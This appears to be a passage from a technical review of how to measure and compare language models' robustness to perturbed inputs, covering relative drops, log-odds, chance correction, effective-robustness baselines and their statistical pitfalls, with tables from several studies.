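| GSM8K | LLaDA | 0.625 → 0.434 | 0.306 | 19.1 | 0.78 |
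| | Llama-3 | 0.460 → 0.245 | 0.470 | 21.5 | 0.97 |
| ARC | LLaDA | 0.860 → 0.643 | 0.252 | 21.7 | 1.23 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.840 → 0.542 | 0.354 | 29.8 | 1.49 |
| TriviaQA | Dream | 0.220 → 0.144 | 0.345 | 7.6 | 0.52 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.400 → 0.267 | 0.333 | 13.3 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | Dream | 0.190 → 0.121 | 0.374 | 6.9 | 0.53 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.825 → 0.568 | 0.315 | 25.7 | 1.28 |
| ARC | Dream | 0.815 → 0.649 | 0.204 | 16.6 | 0.87 |
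| | Qwen2.5 | 0.900 → 0.720 | 0.200 | 18.0 | 1.25 |

LLaDA's drop is smaller than Llama-3's on all three scales in all three tasks. In every task, Dream's relative drop is larger than Qwen2.5's, but its drops in points and log-odds are smaller.

The reversal affects the study's main conclusion, that robustness to everyday noise depends on a model's particular weights and not on the diffusion design. Yadav and colleagues conclude this because LLaDA's advantage doesn't recur in Dream. By relative drop, Dream is significantly worse than Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (p = 0.013) and not significantly different on the other two tasks. But in points or log-odds, the diffusion model loses less than its autoregressive partner in all six comparisons.

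The paper attributes Dream's low TriviaQA score to weaker factual knowledge and says the gap in clean accuracy does not skew the comparison because its measure divides by clean accuracy. Division guarantees this only if equally sensitive models lose the same fraction of their clean accuracy. On GSM8K, a model that starts at 0.190 and is exactly as sensitive as Qwen2.5 would fall to 0.131 if sensitivity is measured by relative drop, to 0.061 if it is measured by log-odds, and to an impossible −0.067 if it is measured in points. Dream fell to 0.121, which is slightly worse than expected by relative drop and much better than expected by log-odds.

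### When equal shares are a reasonable expectation

The drop in points is clearly the wrong measure of sensitivity in that comparison because Dream could lose at most 19 points, but choosing between the relative drop and log-odds is harder.

The relative drop is the right measure if, under noise, a model keeps each of its correct answers with the same probability s, whatever else it knows, and noise never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then A(p) = s·A(0), and the relative drop is 1 − s. This seems plausible for factual recall, where a typo can stop a model from recalling a fact it knows, and the number of other facts it knows shouldn't matter much.

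Dividing by the clean score also cancels some faults in the evaluation. If a bad setting spoils half of a model's answers on clean and noisy prompts alike, it halves the drop in points but leaves the relative drop unchanged. Such faults are a real possibility with Dream. Yadav and colleagues used its developers' recommended settings but warn that the default in a popular software library makes Dream's results three to four times worse on tasks with long answers.

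Log-odds is a suitable scale if noise makes every question harder by a similar amount. In that case, a strong model should keep a larger share of its correct answers than a weak one, because it answers many questions correctly by a wide margin. Qwen2.5's log-odds fell by 1.28, which left it with 69% of its clean accuracy. The same fall would have left Dream with 32% of its own, but Dream kept 64%, which is why it looks so robust on this scale.

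An evaluator could help decide between these accounts by taking the questions that both models answered correctly on clean prompts and comparing how many each still gets right under noise. Dream answered only 38 of the 200 math problems correctly, so a difference of five percentage points would amount to about two questions. The full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems would provide about 250 correct answers from Dream. Dream also picks tokens partly at random, so the evaluator should repeat the clean run to see how many correct answers are lost without any noise.

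### An unstable denominator

A small clean score makes the relative drop fragile. If Dream had answered 35 clean math problems correctly instead of 38, with the same average accuracy under noise, its relative drop would have been 0.309. Computed in the same way, Qwen2.5's is 0.312, so the order would have flipped. (The published values, 0.374 and 0.315, are slightly higher than the average accuracies imply. One possible reason is that the researchers counted conditions in which noise raised accuracy as a drop of zero, since they define the measure as running from 0 to 1.)

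The p-value of 0.013 doesn't reflect this fragility. Yadav and colleagues calculated it by treating the 32 conditions as independent observations, but all 32 use the same 200 questions and clean score. A paired bootstrap over the questions would be fairer.

Yadav and colleagues also ran a smaller check that damaged the question but not the instructions. It used three kinds of noise at a 20% rate, with 50 questions per task for Dream and Qwen2.5. Dream's relative drop was now smaller than Qwen2.5's in all three tasks, and on GSM8K it was 0.383 against 0.460. They consider these differences close to the noise floor, and the sample is tiny. If Dream's clean accuracy was again about 19%, it had only nine or ten correct answers to lose, so each one moved its relative drop by about 0.1. Still, the check gives little support to the idea that Dream is the more fragile model.

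The clean score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, measured a clean GSM8K accuracy of 0.748 for Llama-3-8B and 0.702 for LLaDA-8B. Yadav and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.460 for Llama-3-8B and 0.625 for LLaDA-8B. Feng and colleagues put eight worked examples in Llama-3's prompts and five in LLaDA's, while Yadav and colleagues used none.

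Feng and colleagues studied noise in a model's weights, such as analog computing chips introduce, not noise in the text. With this noise, Llama-3's score fell to 0.512 and LLaDA's to 0.628. The interval between LLaDA's clean and noisy scores lies inside Llama-3's, so LLaDA lost less on every common scale. None of the six comparisons in Yadav and colleagues' study meets this condition. LLaDA against Llama-3 on ARC comes closest, and misses only because LLaDA's clean score was two points (four questions) higher.

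### Correcting for guesses

The chance floor, near zero on TriviaQA and GSM8K but 25% on a four-option test like ARC, distorts the relative drop. Suppose noise makes a share d of the questions unreadable, and the model guesses on those with a success rate of c. Then

$$A(p)=(1-d)\,A(0)+d\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{A(0)-A(p)}{A(0)-c}$$

With d at 40% and c at 25%, a model that starts at 90% falls to 64%, and one that starts at 50% falls to 40%. The relative drops are 29% and 20%, so the model with the lower clean score looks more robust. Subtracting c from the clean score in the denominator gives a relative drop of 40% for both models.

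On ARC, this correction raises the relative drop to 0.294 for Dream and 0.277 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's advantage grows from 0.004 to 0.017, though Dream still loses fewer points. LLaDA's corrected drop is still smaller than Llama-3's, at 0.356 against 0.505.

The correction assumes that a confused model still picks one of the options. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found an average drop rate of 83% for Vicuna on a sentiment test with two possible answers. A drop that large would reduce even a perfect score to 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The attacks must have steered Vicuna toward wrong labels or stopped it from giving a valid label. Noise in an instruction such as "Reply with just the letter" could have a similar effect on ARC, and the true floor would then be below 25%.

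*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports a robustness score, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps when the text is perturbed. It uses HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best of four endings for a passage, and perturbs the text in five ways, including random capitals and repeated characters. In the table, the Transformer uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while LlamaByte and H-Net (pool) read raw bytes.

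| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Drop in points | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.5 | 30.9 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| LlamaByte | 40.5 | 30.7 | 9.8 | 36.9 |
| H-Net (pool) | 54.7 | 36.1 | 18.6 | 37.3 |

LlamaByte's robustness score is almost twice the Transformer's, although both models are about six points above chance on perturbed text. LlamaByte scores higher because its clean accuracy was only 15.5 points above chance, compared with 29.5 for the Transformer. H-Net (pool) gives better evidence that reading bytes can help, because it matched the Transformer on clean text and was five points more accurate on perturbed text, yet its robustness score is almost the same as LlamaByte's. Correcting for chance removes the effect of lucky guesses, but it doesn't make scores comparable between models with very different clean accuracies.

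### Measuring from the top or from the bottom

Similar drops from different starting points can support opposite conclusions. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem when they compared language models with people in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*. In a Winograd schema, the reader must work out which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. The researchers rewrote 285 such sentences in up to seven ways that keep the answer the same, such as changing the tense or the names. People started at 97.9% accuracy and lost 3.8 points on average, while the model XLNet started at 64.6% and lost 2.8.

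Abdou and colleagues offered two readings of such similar declines. People suffered more if the declines are measured from a perfect score, since their error rate nearly tripled, from 2.1% to about 5.9%, while XLNet's rose by less than a tenth, from 35.4% to 38.2%. If they are measured from the 50% expected by chance, XLNet's loss is more serious because it started closer to chance. It lost 19% of its margin above chance, and people lost 8% of theirs.

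The relative drop measures the fall in a model's score as a fraction of its clean score. Measuring the growth in its error rate instead can change which model looks more robust, even for LLaDA, whose advantage held on the three scales in the table. On GSM8K, LLaDA's error rate rose by 51%, from 0.375 to 0.566, and Llama-3's rose by 40%, from 0.540 to 0.755, so Llama-3 is more robust on math by this measure. The diffusion model is still more robust in the other five comparisons.

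Abdou and colleagues preferred a measure that needs no clean score: the share of rewritten sentences for which the answer stays the same. By this measure, people were 94% stable, and three models without task-specific training were between 75% and 81% stable. But high stability doesn't imply competence. A simple baseline that chose answers by word association was 96% stable and only 54% accurate. Its answers rarely changed because it relied little on how the words fit together.

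### Effect sizes and shares of variance

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, objected to the performance drop rate on other grounds. Ordinary perturbations sometimes improve an answer, and the drop rate treats gains and losses very differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%. If the original score is zero and the perturbed score isn't, the rate is undefined. They suggested an effect size called Cohen's h:

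$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{A(p)}-2\arcsin\sqrt{A(0)}$$

Cohen's h ranges from −π to π, and swapping the two accuracies changes only its sign. Statisticians use the arcsine because it makes random error about equally large at every accuracy, so a given h is about equally easy to detect wherever a model starts. For the average accuracies on GSM8K, the fall in h is 0.19 for Dream and 0.57 for Qwen2.5, which are a small and a medium effect by Cohen's rules of thumb. The diffusion model has the smaller drop in all six comparisons, whether the drop is measured in h, percentage points or log-odds.

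Ackerman and colleagues apply the formula to each question separately, divide by π and then average. This changes what the number means, because the score on an original question is either 0 or 1. With a single perturbed version per question, each question contributes −1, 0 or 1, and the average is the change in accuracy. With several versions, the average differs somewhat from the change in accuracy but still depends heavily on the clean score.

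Their results for seven models show this. On PopQA, a set of hard factual questions, the average absolute effect was smallest (0.06) for Flan-T5-XXL and Granite-Instruct, which answered only 13% and 16% of the original questions correctly. It was largest (0.16) for Mixtral, which had the highest accuracy, 39%. Dividing each model's effect by its clean accuracy gives between 0.38 and 0.47 for all seven, so most of the apparent differences in robustness follow from the clean scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the pattern reverses, as it did in the invented example with an easy and a hard benchmark. The most accurate model, Flan-UL2 (97%), had the smallest effect, and the two least accurate, at 81% and 84%, had the largest.

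*Brittlebench* instead normalizes by the total variance in whether a model's answers are correct. It splits this variance into two parts, one from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model and one from questions whose outcome changes with the wording. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. Suppose that two models each get 8% of questions right under half of the wordings. If one model always gets another 91% right and the other always gets another 46% right, the brittleness score is 42% for the stronger model and 8% for the weaker one. The unstable questions contribute the same variance in both models, but the total is smaller for the stronger model because nearly all its other answers are right.

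### Choosing a scale for accuracy

| Measure | Equally sensitive models would | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | lose the same number of answers per hundred | counting the extra wrong answers a service will give |
| Relative drop | lose the same share of their correct answers | questions without answer options, where guesses rarely succeed |
| Chance-corrected drop | lose the same share of their accuracy above guessing | multiple-choice questions that the model still answers in a valid form |
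| Growth in errors | multiply their error rate by the same factor | models that rarely fail, where each error is costly |
| Drop in log-odds | have their odds of being right cut by the same factor | tests where noise makes all questions harder by a similar amount |
| Cohen's h | show equally detectable changes | deciding how many questions a test needs |

The relative drop corrects for much less when models score near the top of a test, because dividing by a clean score close to 100% barely changes the drop in points. Suppose one model falls from 99% to 98% and another from 95% to 90%. Their relative drops are 1.0% and 5.3%, so the second model looks five times as sensitive. But both models' error rates double, and their log-odds fall by similar amounts, 0.70 and 0.75.

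## Many models at once: a baseline fitted to clean performance

Each measure so far fixes in advance a rule for how much an equally sensitive model with a different clean score should lose under perturbation. An evaluator with only two models has to pick such a rule, but with dozens of models, the evaluator can estimate it from how perturbed scores vary with clean scores.

### Height above the line

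The procedure has four steps:

1. Score many models on a clean test and on a shifted one, which may be a corrupted copy or a new test from a different source.
2. Plot each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, both in log-odds.
3. Fit a straight line through a chosen set of baseline models.
4. For any model, find the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from its clean accuracy, and subtract it from the shifted accuracy that the model achieved.

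The result is the model's effective robustness, ρ. If logit converts an accuracy to log-odds and expit converts it back, then

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\left(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\right),\qquad \rho=A(p)-\beta(A(0))$$

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced the measure with a pair of models. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted test but lost 14 points to A's five. Suppose that the baseline models lie on a line with w = 0.8 and b = 0. The line predicts 75.2% for a model that starts at 80% and 85.3% for one that starts at 90%. A is then almost exactly on the line, and B is nine points below it.

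The earlier measures are special cases in which the evaluator chooses the line instead of fitting it. Equal drops in points correspond to a line with slope 1 on ordinary axes, equal relative drops to a line through the origin, and equal drops in log-odds to a line with slope 1 on log-odds axes. Fitting the line replaces the additivity assumption with an estimate, but it assumes that a model from any family that is as sensitive as the baseline models would fall on the same line.

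A model with an effective robustness of zero is as fragile as the baseline models, which may be very fragile. A model with a positive value can still be the worse choice. When Taori and colleagues tested image models on neighboring frames of a video, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on one common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training.

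### Where the lines came from

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They used the 78 models with standard training to fit a line predicting shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. Clean accuracy explained almost all the variance in shifted accuracy on a new version of the ImageNet test set (r² = 1.00), and between 83% and 95% on three other new test sets. Most techniques designed to improve robustness left models on the line. The exceptions, on several shifts, were some of the models trained on larger and more varied data, which scored above it.

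Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. If the same is true of language models, a fitted baseline would correct for differences in clean loss that come from size and amount of training.

The lines don't always appear. Miller and colleagues found a close fit when they added artificial fog to small photographs (R² = 0.99) but not when they added random pixel noise, which is arguably more similar to random typos. On images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relationship negative,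 so that models with better clean accuracy do worse under shift.

The way an evaluator selects test items can also bend the baseline. One of Taori and colleagues' test sets contained only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and accuracy rose steeply among more accurate models, so the researchers had to fit two line segments. Typos chosen because they fool one reference model could produce a similar bend.

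Different kinds of models can also follow different lines. *Accuracy on the Line* reports a separate line for models pretrained on ImageNet when they were tested on wildlife photographs. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found separate lines for ordinary image classifiers and for models that learn from images and text together. Replacing clean accuracy with a measure of how serious each model's mistakes were put the two groups on one line for most of the test sets. An evaluator who fitted a single line to clean accuracy would have credited one whole group with extra robustness.

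### The choice of clean test

The choice of clean test can put model families on separate lines. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. On the same shifted test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line when the clean score was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' line when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

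In each case, the models that looked robust had not trained on data like the clean test. This lowers their clean scores, so the fitted line predicts low shifted scores, and their actual shifted scores are higher.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one clean test for each training distribution and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\left(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\right)$$

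Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two clean tests. The plane is fitted to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of both. The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over four shifted tests.

| Models | One clean test | Two clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION, another captioned web collection | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet (in the comparison with LAION) | −5.05 | −0.02 |

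The YFCC and LAION models are trained with the method of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and had earlier seemed unusually robust. When the baseline used two clean tests, nearly all of that advantage disappeared. The baseline also fit better, explaining 94% of the variance across 107 models tested on sketches, up from 28%.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, had already traced CLIP's advantage to which images it was trained on. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on the pairs. It roughly followed the line of ordinary ImageNet models, which ruled out learning from captions as the cause. They also ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. However,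 they used ImageNet as the only clean test, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the effect was on the clean score.

The same problem probably affects comparisons of language models. Because GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, its clean loss on Wikipedia passages is higher than its general ability would suggest. A fitted baseline would therefore predict a high perturbed loss for GPT-2, and its actual loss could be lower even if it handles typos no better than the other models.

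An evaluator could add a second clean corpus, such as web pages of the kind GPT-2 trained on, and predict perturbed loss from both. But Shi and colleagues warn that their method requires knowing what every model trained on, and most developers don't publish this. It also requires many baseline models. Chan and colleagues' six checkpoints are too few to fit both a plane with three coefficients and a difference between families. A simpler partial remedy is to use text written after every model's knowledge cutoff. No model can have memorized it, although its style may still be more familiar to some families.

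### Lines for language models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language, using more than 350 models. The clean test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted tests were 15 other question sets. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training questions followed one line, even though their architectures and pretraining data differed. Model size made little difference to effective robustness among the fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT models.

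Zero-shot and few-shot models, which were not fine-tuned, lay well above that line. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best few-shot model, but the two were about equal on the other sets. Fine-tuning on SQuAD makes SQuAD an especially favorable test for the fine-tuned models, so part of the gap may be the effect that Shi and colleagues found in images.

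These shifts used new questions from other sources, whereas recent studies that alter existing questions give mixed evidence for a common line. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, using 100 questions per dataset and 24 variants of each question. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer every time. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency, with a slope of 1.05, and they concluded that robustness largely follows from mastering a task.

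But the points on their plot combine models and tasks, from movie reviews that every model classified with at least 95% accuracy to graduate-level science questions. A tight line across such different tasks shows mainly that models answer easy questions consistently. Models can still differ in consistency on a single task. On a set of yes/no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one percentage point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. To compare families, an evaluator needs to fit the line across models on a single task.

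*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and tested 34 models. Among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones answered more consistently (correlation 0.79), but among smaller models they answered less consistently (−0.51). Six of the models scored about 24%, with nearly identical results on every benchmark, probably because each chose the same option for every question. The accuracy of such models doesn't fall when the wording changes, and including them in a baseline would pull the fit toward them.

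*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports clean and perturbed scores for ten recent models, enough to fit a line. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks. The perturbations removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. The benchmarks were APEX-Agents, which contains professional tasks in fields such as law and banking, and Toolathlon, which contains tasks across many software applications. The table gives the published relative drops. It also gives effective robustness, in points, calculated from a log-odds line fitted to the ten models on each benchmark, so each model is compared with this group.

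| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Relative drop | Effective robustness | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | +11.5 | 34 → 29.7 | 12.6% | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | +4.1 | 32 → 28.3 | 11.6% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | +13.0 | 32 → 24.1 | 24.7% | −1.6 |
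| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | −25.2 | 28 → 21.4 | 23.6% | +0.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | +6.0 | 32 → 23.0 | 28.1% | −2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | +6.0 | 24 → 16.4 | 31.7% | −0.2 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | +4.8 | 16 → 8.3 | 48.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | −12.9 | 12 → 7.1 | 40.8% | +1.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | −3.4 | 16 → 7.1 | 55.6% | −1.9 |
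| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | −10.3 | 24 → 18.7 | 22.1% | +2.1 |

On Toolathlon, the fitted line explains 95% of the variance in perturbed log-odds, and no model is more than three points from it. The three models with the lowest clean scores have the three largest relative drops. The line predicts that a model starting at 16% will lose 44% of its score and one starting at 34% will lose 17%, so clean scores account for most of the differences in relative drop. GLM-5.2 has the largest relative drop, but Kimi-K3 is furthest below the line.

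On APEX-Agents, the line explains only 48% of the variance, and clean scores predict losses poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both start at 64%, but Qwen3.8-Max loses almost three times as much. Because their clean scores are equal, Qwen3.8-Max is less robust on every scale, and the comparison needs no fitted line. When a model has no counterpart with the same clean score, the line estimates the final score that such a counterpart would have had, but here the estimate is rough.

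Effective robustness on one test may not predict effective robustness on another, so a model above the line for typos may be below it for shuffled words. Xu and colleagues found that the ten models ranked almost independently on the two benchmarks. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this within single training runs. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored checkpoints on the training task and on seven other test sets. For each of the seven, they subtracted the score predicted from the training task, then correlated the remainders across test sets. Some pairs correlated positively and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another.

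### Rankings and variance in *Brittlebench*

*Brittlebench* compares models' robustness using rankings and variance. It applies four groups of meaning-preserving changes to standard benchmarks: word-level edits such as typos, padding with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. Its main experiments cover GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen3 models. The worst word-level edit lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst padding lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6, so the choice of perturbation largely determines how different the models look.

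A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap among the 15 pairs as a change. Padding with quotation marks or newlines disturbed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no examples. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

Lunardi and colleagues, by contrast, described their rankings as stable, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 between original and paraphrased questions. The two findings are compatible because the 34 models in the Lunardi study ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart to change order. Even a τ of 0.9 would allow about 28 of the 561 pairs to do so. Rankings are least reliable for models with similar clean scores, where the choice of scale also has the least effect on judgments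 of sensitivity.

If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the split of variance behind the brittleness score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{questions}}\left(E[Y\mid\text{question}]\right)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{questions}}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\text{question})\right]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

Brittleness accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each wording only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run with the same wording.

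Brittleness made up more than half the variance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that models have reached similar competence and now differ mainly in how they handle surface changes. Guessing could produce the same pattern, at least on GPQA. A model that guesses again among four options each time a question is reworded is right about a quarter of the time on every question, so almost all its variance counts as brittleness.

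### Clean scores that barely overlap

A fitted line is most reliable for a model whose clean score falls between those of the baseline models. In the APEX-Agents results, Kimi-K3 has the lowest clean score, at 40%, and the next-lowest model scores 56%, so Kimi-K3 strongly affects the line used to judge it. Refitting the line without it raises Kimi-K3's effective robustness from 6.0 to 10.7 points.

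In Chan and colleagues' control experiment with random tokens, both Qwen2.5 models start from a lower clean loss than every GPT-2 model. Extending the GPT-2 trend to Qwen2.5-1.5B explained about 0.21 of the 0.69 nats between it and GPT-2 XL, but this assumes that the trend continues unchanged into a range where nobody tested a GPT-2 model.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, warn that trends among low-accuracy models may not hold at high accuracy unless the models share training data, loss function and labels. When they analysed more than 650 image models with varied training data, they compared average accuracy on the shifted tests instead of fitting lines.

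### Lucky clean scores

Error in the clean score causes two further problems. One is regression to the mean: a score that is high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time. Suppose ten models each have a 60% chance of completing any task, and an evaluator runs each on 25 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 75% on average, but only about 60% when rerun on similar tasks, even without corruption. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score of the ten models on APEX-Agents, equivalent to 22 tasks out of 25, so luck may have contributed to its 41-point drop, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

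The other problem is that error flattens the fitted line. If w is the true slope and the errors are independent of the true scores, the expected slope in a large set of models is

$$w\times\frac{\text{variance of true clean scores}}{\text{variance of true clean scores}+\text{variance of the errors}}$$

If true clean scores have a variance of 0.5 across models and measurement noise adds 0.1, both in log-odds, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.83. A model that is one unit better than average on clean text then appears 0.17 above the fitted line even if it lies on the true one, a gap of almost three points of accuracy near 80%. A model one unit worse than average appears equally far below the fitted line. Noise in the clean scores therefore makes strong models look more robust than they are and weak models look less robust.

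The remedy is to measure clean performance more than once. *Position* (2025) estimated the accuracy of seven models from three families using 20 natural rewordings of each question instead of the original wording alone. This made the error bars much narrower and changed some rankings. On one benchmark, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher on the original wording but lower across the rewordings.

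### Lord's paradox

Even with perfect measurements, subtraction and regression can disagree about which family is more sensitive. In 1967, the psychometrician Frederic Lord gave an example in which the average weights of male and female students both stayed the same over a year. Comparing average changes shows no difference between the sexes, but comparing men and women with the same starting weight shows that the men gained more. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023) presents the example as a 50-year-old warning about using change scores in observational data.

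Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that the arithmetic of the two methods differs in one number. In the notation for two families, both calculate

$$[A(p)-B(p)]-\beta\,[A(0)-B(0)]$$

Subtraction sets β to 1, while regression estimates β as the slope of perturbed scores on clean scores. The two invented families have a perturbed gap of 0.3 and a clean gap of 0.5. Subtraction gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so A looks less sensitive. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.05, so A looks more sensitive. The comparison reverses at a slope of 0.6.

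The same calculation shows how much Chan and colleagues' comparisons of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 depend on subtraction. GPT-2 looks less sensitive than Qwen2.5 to 5% random tokens only if the slope is above 0.74, and more sensitive to 30% shuffling only if the slope is below 1.5. In the five comparisons that passed the containment rule, GPT-2 looks less sensitive at any positive slope.

Ding and Li also show that, when the slope is below 1, the true effect lies between the two methods' estimates if either parallel trends or the regression assumption holds. Regression assumes that, without treatment, groups with the same earlier outcome would have had the same later one. If neither assumption holds, the true effect can lie outside this range. For 5% random tokens and a slope of 0.5, the range would run from −0.15 to +0.14, so the data would not show which family is more sensitive.

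Correcting for a gap in clean loss between families also requires the right slope, which is how perturbed loss rises with clean loss from strong models to weak ones on the same passages. Ding and Li's regressions use individual people or places, and the obvious counterpart in a test of two models is the passage. An evaluator with 300 passages can easily estimate how perturbed loss rises with clean loss from easy passages to hard ones, but that slope may be quite different from the slope across models. Two families provide only two points for estimating the slope across models, and the line between those points already includes any difference in the families' sensitivity.

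## Curves over noise levels: do families degrade alike?

An evaluator with only two families can still gather more evidence by testing them at more perturbation rates, because the result at one rate often doesn't hold at others. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, random characters raised GPT-2's loss by 0.05 nats more than Qwen2.5's at a 5% rate, but by 0.70 nats less at 30%.

Two models with equal clean scores can also swap ranks as the noise increases. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of the math problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode both solved 96% of the clean problems. DeepSeek-Chat was ahead with one inserted character (82% against 80%) and with two (61% against 52%), but behind with three (33% against 37%).

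In principle, curves can cross anywhere. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, however a finite list of perturbation sizes is split into two groups, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier makes fewer errors at every size in one group and more at every size in the other. Scores at a few noise levels therefore support claims about the levels in between only if the curves are smooth.

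### What a pair of curves can settle

If two families are equally sensitive in nats, noise raises their losses by equal amounts at each rate, so the gap between their noise curves stays constant. An evaluator who has measured loss at several rates can run the same check on any scale chosen in advance. Under random-token noise, GPT-2's loss goes from 0.592 nats above Qwen2.5's on clean text to 0.710 nats below it at a 50% rate, so these two families aren't equally sensitive in nats.

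But two curves aren't enough to determine which scale is right. If two smooth, steadily rising loss curves never cross, some increasing scale makes the gap between them constant. If A is the family with the higher loss, the scale can increase in any way between the clean losses B(0) and A(0), as long as it rises by one unit in total. As the noise level p grows, B's loss climbs through this range while A's climbs through the next, so each loss A(p) can be given the scale value of B(p) plus one. Repeating this step extends the scale to higher losses, keeping A exactly one unit above B at every noise level.

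With two families, only a crossing of their curves rules out equal sensitivity on every scale. This is the containment rule applied at each noise rate. A third family makes the test stricter, because a single scale must then keep all the gaps constant, and usually no scale can. If one scale, fixed in advance, lines up the curves of nine or 18 models, that is real evidence that they degrade alike.

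### Earlier periods and lighter noise

Economists test for parallel trends in a similar way, by checking whether the two groups moved in parallel before the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews the limits of this check, two of which also apply to noise curves.

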